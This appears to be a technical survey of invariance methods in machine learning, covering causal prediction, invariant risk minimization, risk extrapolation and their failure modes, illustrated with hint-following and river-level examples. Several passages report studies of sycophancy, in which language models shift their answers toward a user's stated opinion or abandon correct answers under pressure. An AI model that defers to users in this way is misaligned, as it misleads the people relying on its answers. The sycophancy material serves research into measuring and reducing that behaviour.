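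$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{logit}(v)$$

where the logit of a probability is its log-odds. A score of 0 means that the model's expressed belief does not follow the user's.

In ordinary conversation, the leading models of August 2026 scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). A score of 28 means that a model that gives B 30% when the user is neutral would give it about 44% when the user is 90% confident in B. Bayes' rule prescribes that shift for users who are right 65% of the time. Scores were higher, from 17 to 70, when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 scored 19 on these tasks. The ranking of models is more reliable than the scores, because every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on conversational prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash.

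### A test with no right answer

A shift in a model's answer is harder to call an error when the question has no correct answer. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested *pragmatic invariance* in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*. It requires a model's output to stay stable when only the text around the sentence it must interpret changes slightly. They had five open models fill a blank with "she" or "he" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". The blank refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown. In some trials, an earlier sentence called the customer's car "her car" or "his car".

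The customer's gender should have no bearing on the mechanic's, but it shifted the pronoun choices of all five models, and in most of them it became the best predictor of the pronoun. Without the earlier sentence, the choices of four models correlated with common stereotypes about who does which job. Adding the sentence mostly weakened or removed these correlations.

A model that merely repeated the last pronoun would show the same shift, so the researchers looked for a dependence that repetition could not explain. They took 180 pairs of sentences, each pair with one pronoun for the mechanic ($X_1$) and one for the customer ($X_2$), and compared the two possible orders. With "she" scored as +1 and "he" as −1, angle brackets for averages and superscripts for the order, they calculated

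$$\Delta C = \big|\langle X_1X_2\rangle^{(1)} - \langle X_1X_2\rangle^{(2)}\big| - \Big(\big|\langle X_1\rangle^{(1)} - \langle X_1\rangle^{(2)}\big| + \big|\langle X_2\rangle^{(1)} - \langle X_2\rangle^{(2)}\big|\Big)$$

The first term is the change in how often the two pronouns match. The part in large brackets subtracts changes in how often each pronoun is "she". If the pronouns always match in both orders, as with simple repetition, $\Delta C$ cannot be above zero. If they always match in one order and always differ in the other, and each is "she" half the time in both orders, $\Delta C$ is 2. Kumar and colleagues call the dependence on context irreducible when $\Delta C$ is positive. They found this in 19% of pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, 27% for gpt-oss-20b, 39% for Gemma 3 12B and 52% for Phi-4.

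These percentages are less reliable than they look. A pair counted if it qualified under either order of the two answer options, and for gpt-oss-20b more than a quarter of pairs qualified with the masculine option first but only 3% with the feminine option first. Any value above zero counted, so sampling noise may explain some borderline pairs. The paper's appendix also calculates the average of $X_1X_2$ by multiplying the separate averages. If these are the same averages as in the large brackets, $\Delta C$ can never be positive, so the reported figures must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that uses probabilities measured with the first pronoun held fixed.

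Even a real shift need not be an error. Neither "she" nor "he" is wrong for the mechanic, and a model that moves from 90% "he" to 50% is closer to the even split that the researchers expect of an unbiased model. Writers may also choose pronouns to help readers tell two people apart, in which case the customer's pronoun carries a little information about the mechanic's. Kumar and colleagues did not test people, and they acknowledge that a human baseline would help.

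Some of the shifts probably come from a different mistake, which is misreading whom the blank refers to. When the researchers asked which of the two people the blank referred to, the models were right between 45% and 74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If a model takes the blank to mean the customer, reusing the customer's pronoun is reasonable. The results show that a bias measured on isolated sentences may not persist in context, whether or not each shift is an error.

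### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues give an exact definition of what it means for an irrelevant attribute to have no effect. Let $X$ be a text, $Y$ the label to predict and $Z$ an attribute that should not matter, such as tone. Write $X(z)$ for the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if, apart from cases with probability zero,

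$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For tone, $X(\text{calm})$ and $X(\text{angry})$ are the same question as the same person would write it when calm and when angry. Ordinary data contain only one of these versions, so nobody can check the definition directly. But an invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence, and this produces a pattern we can look for in ordinary data. Which pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

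In their example of a text that causes its label, the text is a product review and the label is the number of readers who mark it as helpful. The attribute to ignore, $Z$, is whether the review is positive. Suppose that book reviews tend to be positive and that book buyers also give more helpful votes. Positive reviews then get more votes for a reason unrelated to their content. If clarity is unrelated to sentiment, a predictor that uses only how clearly a review describes the product should give the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews. The condition to test is $f(X) \perp Z$, meaning that the predictions $f(X)$ are statistically independent of $Z$.

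Testing this separately among reviews with the same number of votes would be a mistake. A positive review may have many votes because book buyers are generous, while a negative review with as many votes is more likely to have them because it is clear. Clarity and sentiment are therefore related among equally popular reviews, so the invariant predictor would fail the test.

A film review is the opposite case, because the writer's rating comes first and shapes the text. Suppose that 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films in a collection get good ratings. A perfect predictor that ignores genre still predicts "good" twice as often for comedies. Requiring it to predict "good" equally often for both genres would force it to make mistakes. But among films with the same rating, its predictions should not vary with genre, so the condition is $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. This second condition can also apply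 when the text causes the label, if the link between $Y$ and $Z$ comes only from how the data were selected.

School arithmetic is like the product reviews, because the text of the problem determines the answer. Judging from a message whether a customer is satisfied is like the film reviews. Dissatisfied customers write more angry messages, so a model that judged the same share of angry and calm messages to be from satisfied customers would be wrong about many of them.

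Veitch and colleagues trained versions of BERT, an early language model, with a penalty for breaking one condition or the other. On a task where the label causes the text, they made the words "the" and "a" carry irrelevant information, then changed that information. The penalty that matched this causal structure reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%, while the wrong penalty got it no lower than 2.8%. On real reviews where the label also causes the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

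A model can meet the right condition without being counterfactually invariant, because flips in opposite directions can cancel in the overall distribution of answers, as they do in average accuracy. Veitch and colleagues also say it is not obvious how to extend their approach to question answering. Tone can be tested more directly by writing both versions of a question and comparing the answers, as Dokme and colleagues did in *TEMPER*.

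### Ignoring a change that matters

*Excessive invariance* is a failure to respond to a change that should alter the answer. Counterfactual invariance can cause it. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. Detail would then help predict helpfulness votes in every environment, but a predictor that is invariant to sentiment must ignore detail because sentiment influences it. Veitch and colleagues proved that the best invariant predictor is not, in general, the predictor that does best in the worst environment.

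Distress in a request for advice should change some parts of a chat assistant's reply but not others. Suppose a student writes that she has failed an entrance exam and asks what to do next. If her message is calm, a list of resit dates and other courses may be a good reply. If it is full of despair, a good adviser would respond to that first and might check whether she is safe, but the resit dates would be the same. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, contrasts judgments that depend on a point of view, such as whether the salt is to the right of the pepper, with those that do not, such as whether a figure is a square. The student's question about what to do is more like the first kind.

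Evidence of excessive invariance comes mainly from attempts to reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer under pressure and how often they corrected a wrong one after seeing a relevant note. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task cut the rate of abandoning correct answers by 32.9 percentage points, but it also cut the rate of correcting wrong ones by 53.7 points. The pressure message gave a wrong answer as the user's opinion. The model was right only about half the time across the four tasks, so a user's opinion could be some evidence about the answer, and the ideal rate of giving way is probably above zero.

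*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar result for older models. After training on examples that discourage sycophancy, they accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of correct suggestions from users when their own first answers were wrong. This test can't distinguish good judgment from automatic agreement. Every suggestion was correct, so a model that always agreed would have scored 100%.

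A fairer test varies how much weight a suggestion deserves. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that four models from 2026 followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, which is the direction Bayes' rule requires. The researchers judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. They also compared suggestions from users with suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, where half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy sources', while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 barely distinguished between the two kinds of source, although it would look far better than Sonnet 5 in a test that used only users' suggestions.

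## How can data from several environments reveal a stable relation?

After someone decides which changes of context should not matter, data gathered under those changes can show which features predict the answer in the same way every time. Statisticians first worked this out for small tables of numbers, where you can check by hand which features each method selects.

### One coefficient that stays the same

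Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables. To make their example concrete, suppose you want to know the level of a river in a town, $Y$. You have the level upstream, $X_1$, and the reading of a cheap gauge in the town, $X_2$. All three are differences from their averages. Local rain adds to the water from upstream, and the gauge has an error of its own:

$$X_1 \sim N(0, v), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, v), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

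$N(0, v)$ stands for random noise with an average of 0 and a variance of $v$. In this example, $v$ is 1 in a dry region and 9 in a wet one, and each region is an environment.

A least-squares regression of $Y$ on both predictors gives

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{v+1}\,X_1 + \frac{v}{v+1}\,X_2$$

The upstream level differs from $Y$ by an error of variance $v$, and the gauge by an error of variance 1, so the best combination weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance. The coefficients on the upstream level and the gauge are (0.5, 0.5) in the dry region and (0.1, 0.9) in the wet one. Regressing on the gauge alone gives a coefficient of 0.67 in the dry region and 0.95 in the wet one. Regressing on the upstream level alone gives exactly 1 in both regions, and would for any $v$.

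Ordinary training does not find this stable coefficient because it minimizes the average error on the pooled data, an approach called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). With equal amounts of data from the two regions, ERM gives the upstream level a weight of 0.17 and the gauge 0.83. The resulting predictor is more accurate in both regions than the upstream level alone, with mean squared errors of 0.72 in the dry region and 0.94 in the wet one, compared with 1 and 9. But if a faulty gauge in the dry region has an error variance of 100, the ERM predictor's error rises to about 69, while the error from the upstream level alone is still 1.

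### Testing every subset of predictors

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the search for stable predictors into a statistical procedure, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP). It has four steps:

1. Take a subset $S$ of the predictors. The empty subset counts too.
2. Test the hypothesis that the distribution of $Y$ given the predictors in $S$ is the same in every environment.
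3. Repeat this for all subsets, and keep those that the test does not reject at a chosen significance level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
4. Report only the predictors that appear in every subset you kept.

For linear models, you can run a quick version of the test by fitting one regression to the pooled data, using only the predictors in $S$, and checking whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the others.

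The river shows why the last step is necessary, after one change to the example. Let the upstream level have a variance of 1 in the dry region and 9 in the wet one, but let local rain have a variance of 1 in both. With plenty of data, the tests would come out like this:

| Subset | Dry region | Wet region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $Y$ has variance 2 | $Y$ has variance 10 | Rejected |
| Upstream level | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | Kept |
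| Gauge | Coefficient 0.67 | Coefficient 0.91 | Rejected |
| Both | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Kept |

The pair passes because the gauge works equally well in both regions, so nothing in these data shows that it could fail. ICP returns only the upstream level, because that is the only variable the two passing subsets share. Data from a third region with a worse gauge would eliminate the pair directly.

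### What the guarantee covers

Let $S^*$ be a subset for which the hypothesis is true, and $\hat S$ the set that ICP reports. Peters and colleagues proved that

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

$\hat S$ is the intersection of all the subsets that pass the test, so it lies inside $S^*$ whenever $S^*$ passes. The hypothesis for $S^*$ is true, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. Therefore $\hat S$ lies inside $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however many subsets are tested, because the guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$.

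The guarantee limits false inclusions but not omissions. With a single environment, the empty subset always satisfies the hypothesis, so ICP will normally report nothing. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of predictors that ICP can in principle identify. Peters and colleagues showed that, in linear models with normally distributed noise, intervening separately on each predictor is enough to identify every direct cause. In their simulations of 100 kinds of data, ICP kept false selections within the 5% limit, while every competing method reached error rates of 40% or more. But ICP was conservative, and it was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 cases, while a method called LiNGAM was best in 54.

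To read $\hat S$ as a set of causes, you also need the direct causes of $Y$ to satisfy the hypothesis. They do if no unmeasured variable influences both $Y$ and its causes, and if no environment acts on $Y$ directly. An environment may change the predictors in any way, but not the process that produces $Y$ from its causes. Opening a sluice gate in the town would break this rule. For prompts, the rule means that a change of context must be admissible.

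The rule also means that you can group prompts into environments by source or tone, but not by the correct answer or anything the answer influences, such as whether a model got the question right. Grouping by these can make a stable relation differ between environments, or hide differences in an unstable one.

Arjovsky and colleagues' original example breaks the rule, because the variance of the local rain differs between regions and the rain acts on $Y$ directly. For a given upstream level, $Y$ therefore varies much more in the wet region. ICP rejects every subset, including the upstream level, and reports no predictors. This failure is harmless, but a worse one occurs if the true causes fail the test and some other subset passes. Peters and colleagues found that, under some further assumptions, the predictors reported in that case are still at least indirect causes of $Y$. They also suggest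 a looser test that tolerates direct action on $Y$ in a few unidentified environments.

Direct causes are useful even to someone who cares only about prediction. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) explains that the linear predictor that uses them has the smallest worst-case error over all environments that obey the rule, including unobserved ones. In the river example, giving the gauge a weight of $b$ adds $b^2$ times the gauge's error variance to the squared error. Unless $b$ is zero, that term grows without limit as the gauge gets noisier.

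ICP is hard to apply to language models. The number of subsets to test doubles with each extra predictor, so 30 predictors have more than a billion subsets. Researchers can shorten the list beforehand, but text does not come with a list of meaningful predictors. Researchers first need a way to extract features such as "the sum in the question" or "the user's opinion".

### Learning the features

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM) to learn suitable features during training. They split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Let $R^e$ be the *risk*, or average loss, in environment $e$. The objective is

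$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

The outer level of this problem minimizes the total error, and the inner level requires $w$ to be the best classifier for those features in each environment separately. If $\Phi$ passes on both the gauge reading and the upstream level, the best $w$ is (0.5, 0.5) in one region and (0.1, 0.9) in the other, so no single $w$ is best in both. If $\Phi$ passes on only the upstream level, $w = 1$ is best in both regions.

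The constraint has a simple statistical meaning. With squared error, the best prediction from a set of features is the average of $Y$ given those features. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the probability of each answer given the features. One classifier can be best everywhere only if these averages or probabilities agree between environments, at least for feature values that occur in both. Lopez-Paz writes the result for cross-entropy, with no restriction on the form of $w$, as

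$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$$

where $E$ is the label of the environment. Once you know the features, learning which environment an example came from tells you nothing more about the answer.

ICP tests the same kind of condition, but on a given subset of predictors instead of on learned features. With squared error, IRM's condition is weaker, because only the average of $Y$ has to agree across environments. In the original river example, the upstream level therefore passes IRM's condition but fails ICP's because of the extra rain in the wet region. For questions with two possible answers, the two conditions are equally strict, because the probability of one answer determines that of the other.

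IRM allows the distribution of the features to differ between environments, so it does not require representation invariance. It only requires that the same predictor based on those features be best in every environment. The upstream level varies much more in the wet region, so a method that forced the features to have the same distribution in both regions would have to discard it. Similarly, a language model could represent angry and calm prompts differently and still satisfy IRM's condition.

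The two-level problem is too expensive to solve for a neural network, because every constraint contains a minimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1. They let $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself, reduce $w$ to a single number that multiplies it, and fix that number at 1. They then add a penalty if some other number would do better in any environment:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

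The gradient is the slope of the error with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$. A slope of zero means that slightly rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in that environment. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the river example, the slope for squared error is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,(Y - \Phi)]$. For the ERM predictor, it is about +1.11 in the dry region, where smaller predictions would be better, and −1.11 in the wet region, where larger ones would be. These slopes cancel at the ERM solution, but IRMv1 squares them, so they add up. The only linear combinations of the two inputs with a slope of zero in both regions are the upstream level with a coefficient of 1 and the useless predictor that always outputs 0. The first has a total error of 10 and the second 20, so the error term makes the IRMv1 objective lower for the first.

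The result depends on $\lambda$ being large enough. At $\lambda = 1$, the ERM predictor's error and penalty add up to about 4.1, still well below the total of 10 for the upstream level.

Two environments are enough here, but the general guarantee requires far more. It applies to linear models with $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$ (roughly, one that keeps $r$ independent features). Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for these models, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments. If the inputs are vectors of 4,096 numbers and the rank is 64, the guarantee requires more than 4,096 environments. Their proof does not cover nonlinear models, and other researchers later proved that IRM can fail for those models.

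### Equalizing the errors

*Risk extrapolation* uses a simpler signal. A model that relies on a spurious feature will usually make more errors where the feature is less reliable, so unequal errors are a warning sign. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) penalizes the variance of the risks across the $m$ training environments, a method called V-REx:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \ldots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

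Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. With $\beta = 0$, the objective is ERM. With a large $\beta$, training may even increase the error in the easiest environment to bring it closer to the errors in the others.

V-REx works badly when some environments are inherently harder to predict than others. In the original river example, the stable predictor has errors of 1 and 9 because local rain can't be predicted from upstream. The only linear predictor with equal errors in both regions is the gauge reading itself, with an error of 1 in each, so a strong V-REx penalty would select the spurious feature. IRM also did better than V-REx in the paper's own tests with noise that varied between environments. But V-REx beat IRM on versions of the coloured-digits test below in which the mix of inputs also differed between environments. If one source of prompts simply has harder questions, V-REx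 could penalise a model for the extra errors as if they came from reliance on a cue.

### A hint that is usually right

The best-known experiment on IRM uses coloured digits, but its design also describes a framing problem. As an illustration, suppose that a model answers questions with two options, (A) and (B), and that each prompt includes a user's hint. The content of the question points to the right option 75% of the time in every environment. The hint is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test environment, where people write prompts to mislead, it is right only 10% of the time. The content and the hint make their errors independently. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities, in per cent:

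| Probability that | Training, hint right 90% | Training, hint right 80% | Test, hint right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| the hint is right | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| the hint is right when the content agrees | 96 | 92 | 25 |
| the hint is right when the content disagrees | 75 | 57 | 4 |
| the content is right, ignoring the hint | 75 | 75 | 75 |

ERM would learn to follow the hint. In both training environments, the hint is more likely to be right than wrong even when the content contradicts it, so following it gives the highest accuracy, 85% on average. In the test environment, the same model would be right 10% of the time.

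IRM would learn to use the content. A representation that includes the hint violates the condition because the hint's reliability differs between the two training environments. The hint is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, and these figures fall to 75% and 57% when the content disagrees with it. The content alone is right 75% of the time in both. The resulting model scores 10 points lower than ERM in training but still gets 75% in the test.

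In the original experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4 apart from those from 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the shape of a digit matched its label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green to match the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. V-REx later went through the same test. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

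| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

Both invariance methods come close to a network trained without the colours. However, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that researchers obtained such results by tuning on the test set. Researchers have to choose $\lambda$ or $\beta$, and choosing with held-out data from the training environments would favour a model that follows the hint, which scores 85%, over one that uses the content, which scores 75%. In the paper's experiments on a benchmark that holds out each environment in turn, the advantage disappeared when settings were chosen this way. ERM averaged 52.0% on coloured digits, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%.

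In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) applied the design to text. They trained a linear classifier on a small frozen language model to classify book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one version, they inserted a word tied to a particular label throughout each text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. On book reviews, ERM scored 11.7% in the test, while IRM scored 67.2%. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, IRM scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than ERM in the test and 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data.

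IRM's test accuracy tended to rise as the two training environments became more different. If the shortcut were equally reliable in both, IRM would behave like ERM because there would be no difference to detect. So a set of prompts, however large, can't teach a model to ignore users' hints if those hints are right 85% of the time in every environment.

A cue that already means something to the language model is harder to remove cleanly. Grunenwald and colleagues put "Morgan Freeman" into mostly positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" into mostly negative ones. ERM was right 87.0% of the time when the name appeared with its usual verdict and 57.4% when it did not. With a strong penalty, IRM narrowed the gap, scoring 72.6% and 67.1%, but on reviews without an added name it scored 71.6%, compared with 75.9% for ERM.

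### A prompt's context as its environment

Ignoring a hint wastes information if the model can estimate how reliable hints are in the current setting. In the 90% environment, following the hint is 15 points more accurate than relying on the content. Even in the test environment, a model that had detected that the hints were usually wrong could choose the opposite option and be right 90% of the time.

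Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, argue that a model should use its context in this way. They point out that a language model asked for a poem on gravitational fields should write a different poem for a teenager than for a physics graduate. The context identifies the model's environment in much finer detail than a label such as "source 3" could.

Their method, *in-context risk minimization*, trains a transformer on sequences of examples that all come from one environment. The model $h$ predicts the label of each example $x_i$ from that example and the ones before it, whose labels it does not see:

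$$\hat y_i = h(x_i;\ x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

In a new environment, the earlier inputs serve as the context. On handwriting from writers who were not in the training data, ERM recognized 79.3% of characters. The new method scored 78.7% with no context and 87.2% after seeing 25 unlabelled characters by the same writer. For the hardest writer, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 69.3%. Training on sequences that mixed writers gave only 81.1% with the same amount of context, so grouping by writer mattered. The gains on other tasks had a different cause. On images of tumours from an unfamiliar hospital, the method scored 92.0% with no context and ERM scored 68.6%, so most of that improvement must come from the training procedure.

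Gupta and colleagues argue that a model's rule can still be invariant when the model treats the same input differently in different environments, provided you count the context as part of the input. For example, smoking does not cause cancer in every smoker, but the relation becomes more stable as you account for diet, genes and the number of cigarettes. In the hint example, the content and the hint determine the same probabilities in every environment only if you also include the hint's reliability $r$, because Bayes' rule gives the same result for the same three inputs in any environment. A model that applied this rule would use the same mechanism throughout, though its answers would vary with the context.

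A model could estimate $r$ without seeing any correct answers, from how often the hint agrees with the content. If the content is right 75% of the time, the two agree in 70% of prompts when hints are right 90% of the time, in 65% when hints are right 80% of the time, and in 30% when hints are right 10% of the time. But the model would not learn from the two training environments what to do when agreement falls to 30%. Gupta and colleagues' guarantee for new environments has a similar limit. It assumes a simple form for the data, and it covers a new environment only if that environment resembles one from training more closely than it resembles any training environment with the two labels swapped.

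Gupta and colleagues also warn that a model which adapts to its context might rely on harmful spurious correlations that predict well in that context. Sycophancy could arise this way if a model treats a user's opinions as a guide to which answers are correct in the conversation. Their experiments used only images, with up to 100 earlier examples from the same environment. A single prompt with one angry remark or one expert's opinion gives a model much less information.

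## When do invariance methods settle on the wrong relation?

IRM found the stable relation in the river example and came close to it with the coloured digits. Each example had one spurious feature whose reliability clearly differed between two environments. Within two years of the original paper, researchers proved that a predictor that relies on a spurious feature can also pass IRM's test when there are more such features, the model is more flexible, or the practical form of the penalty is used.

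### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, some invariant features $z_c$ and $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$:

$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The averages $\mu_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ can differ. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the representation is also linear, IRM is guaranteed to find the best invariant predictor only when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

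Invariance methods can settle on the wrong relation because unstable features can add up to a stable one. Suppose +1 stands for answer (A) and −1 for (B), and each prompt contains two cues, the user's lean and an expert's lean, both with a noise variance of 1. In one environment, the user leans towards the right answer by 2 on average and the expert by 1. In another, the user leans by 1 and the expert by 2. Neither cue is stable, but their sum $s$ averages 3 towards the right answer in both environments. The log-odds of (A) given $s$ are $3s$ in both, so IRM's constraint can't rule out $s$.

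The sum of the cues can also look more accurate than the content. If the content's average is one standard deviation from zero, the content alone is right 84% of the time and the sum 98%. But in a new environment where the user leans by −2 and the expert by 1, the sum is right only 24% of the time.

A third training environment with leans of 3 and 1 would expose the problem, because no weighting of the two cues gives the same average in all three environments. Each environment adds one equation and each spurious feature adds one unknown weight, so a false solution normally remains possible until there are more environments than spurious features.

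### Right near the training data, wrong elsewhere

Arjovsky and colleagues had tried to extend their guarantee to nonlinear models and left it to future work, though they noted that two environments were often enough in experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed why a general guarantee is hard to get. They constructed a predictor that behaves in two ways:

1. Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of its examples.
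2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, use every feature, as ERM would.

In high dimensions, almost no training example falls outside the balls. With 500 spurious features and balls whose squared radius is 1.5 times the average squared distance from the centre, fewer than one example in six million falls outside them, according to the paper's bound. IRM's penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant.

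In an environment far enough from all the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like an ERM predictor. If the spurious features there are also correlated strongly enough with the wrong label, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof of the 97% result assumes that the training environments resemble one another.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training a real network would find it. Still, a near-zero penalty is no evidence that a flexible model will ignore a cue in unfamiliar prompts. Environments covering the full range of spurious features would solve the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM should then do just as well. Their results also apply to methods that equalize errors, such as V-REx.

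### One cue and unlimited data

A single cue can make the practical penalty, IRMv1, settle on the wrong relation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an abstract version of the coloured digits that has only two bits of input. In terms of hints, suppose the content of a question points to the right answer 90% of the time in every environment. The user's hint is right 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test.

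Code (A) as +1 and (B) as −1. Let $p$ be the predictor's output when content and hint both point to (A), and $q$ its output when the content points to (A) and the hint to (B). For (B), the signs are reversed. If the hint is wrong with probability $h$, IRMv1's penalty for squared error is zero when

$$(0.9 - 0.8h)\,p^2 + (0.1 + 0.8h)\,q^2 = (0.9 - h)\,p + (h - 0.1)\,q$$

Both sides are linear in $h$, so a pair $(p, q)$ that satisfies the equation for two values of $h$ satisfies it for all of them. Comparing the terms that contain $h$ shows that either $p = q$ or $p + q = 1.25$. The first case gives the useless predictor that always outputs 0 and the one that outputs 0.8, which ignores the hint. The second case gives two predictors that use the hint, with $p$ and $q$ equal to 0.956 and 0.294 in either order.

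Among the predictors with no penalty, IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ takes the one with the lowest training error. The losses here are half the squared error:

| Predictor | $p$ | $q$ | Loss, hint right 80% | Loss, hint right 75% | Loss in test, hint right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
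| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on the hint more than ERM does. Its penalty only checks whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would reduce the error. In the first environment, the best outputs are 0.95 when content and hint agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The predictor is slightly too confident in one case and not confident enough in the other, and no single multiplier fixes both. Exact IRM would reject this predictor, because the best output under disagreement is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other.

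These figures come from exact probabilities, so more data would not change them. Adding more environments would not change them either, as long as the hint were right more than 72% of the time in each.

The losses in this example overstate the practical harm. All three trained predictors follow the content whenever it conflicts with the hint, so they choose the right answer 90% of the time even in the test and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained small networks on coloured digits with these settings, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. The false solutions also disappear when the content is right less than about 85% of the time, which is why they didn't appear in the original experiment, where it was right 75% of the time.

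*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) fixes this case by combining IRMv1 with V-REx's penalty on unequal errors. The penalty favors the right solution, which has a loss of 0.18 in both training environments, over the false one, which has losses of 0.15 and 0.17. The combined method has the same weakness as V-REx when some environments are harder than others.

Exact IRM can also fail. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two features that each have a stable relation to the answer, although no combination of them does, so IRM has to pick one. It picks the feature that is informative more often in training, even if that feature is nearly always blank elsewhere. Exact IRM is also sensitive to sampling noise. When the penalty had to be exactly zero, shifting the probabilities in three environments by at most half a percentage point made IRM choose the predictor that always outputs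 0. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose its value.

### A contest with well-tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM, under equal conditions. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven sets of images, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest with 20 random choices of settings, and repeated the entire study three times. This took 45,900 networks. Average accuracy on the held-out domains, in per cent, depended more on how they chose the settings than on the method:

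| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| A training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by as much as one point. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the image sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that it did so because of a larger network, careful tuning and *data augmentation*, which is training on altered copies of each picture, such as crops and changes of colour. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since it teaches a network to ignore whatever the alterations change.

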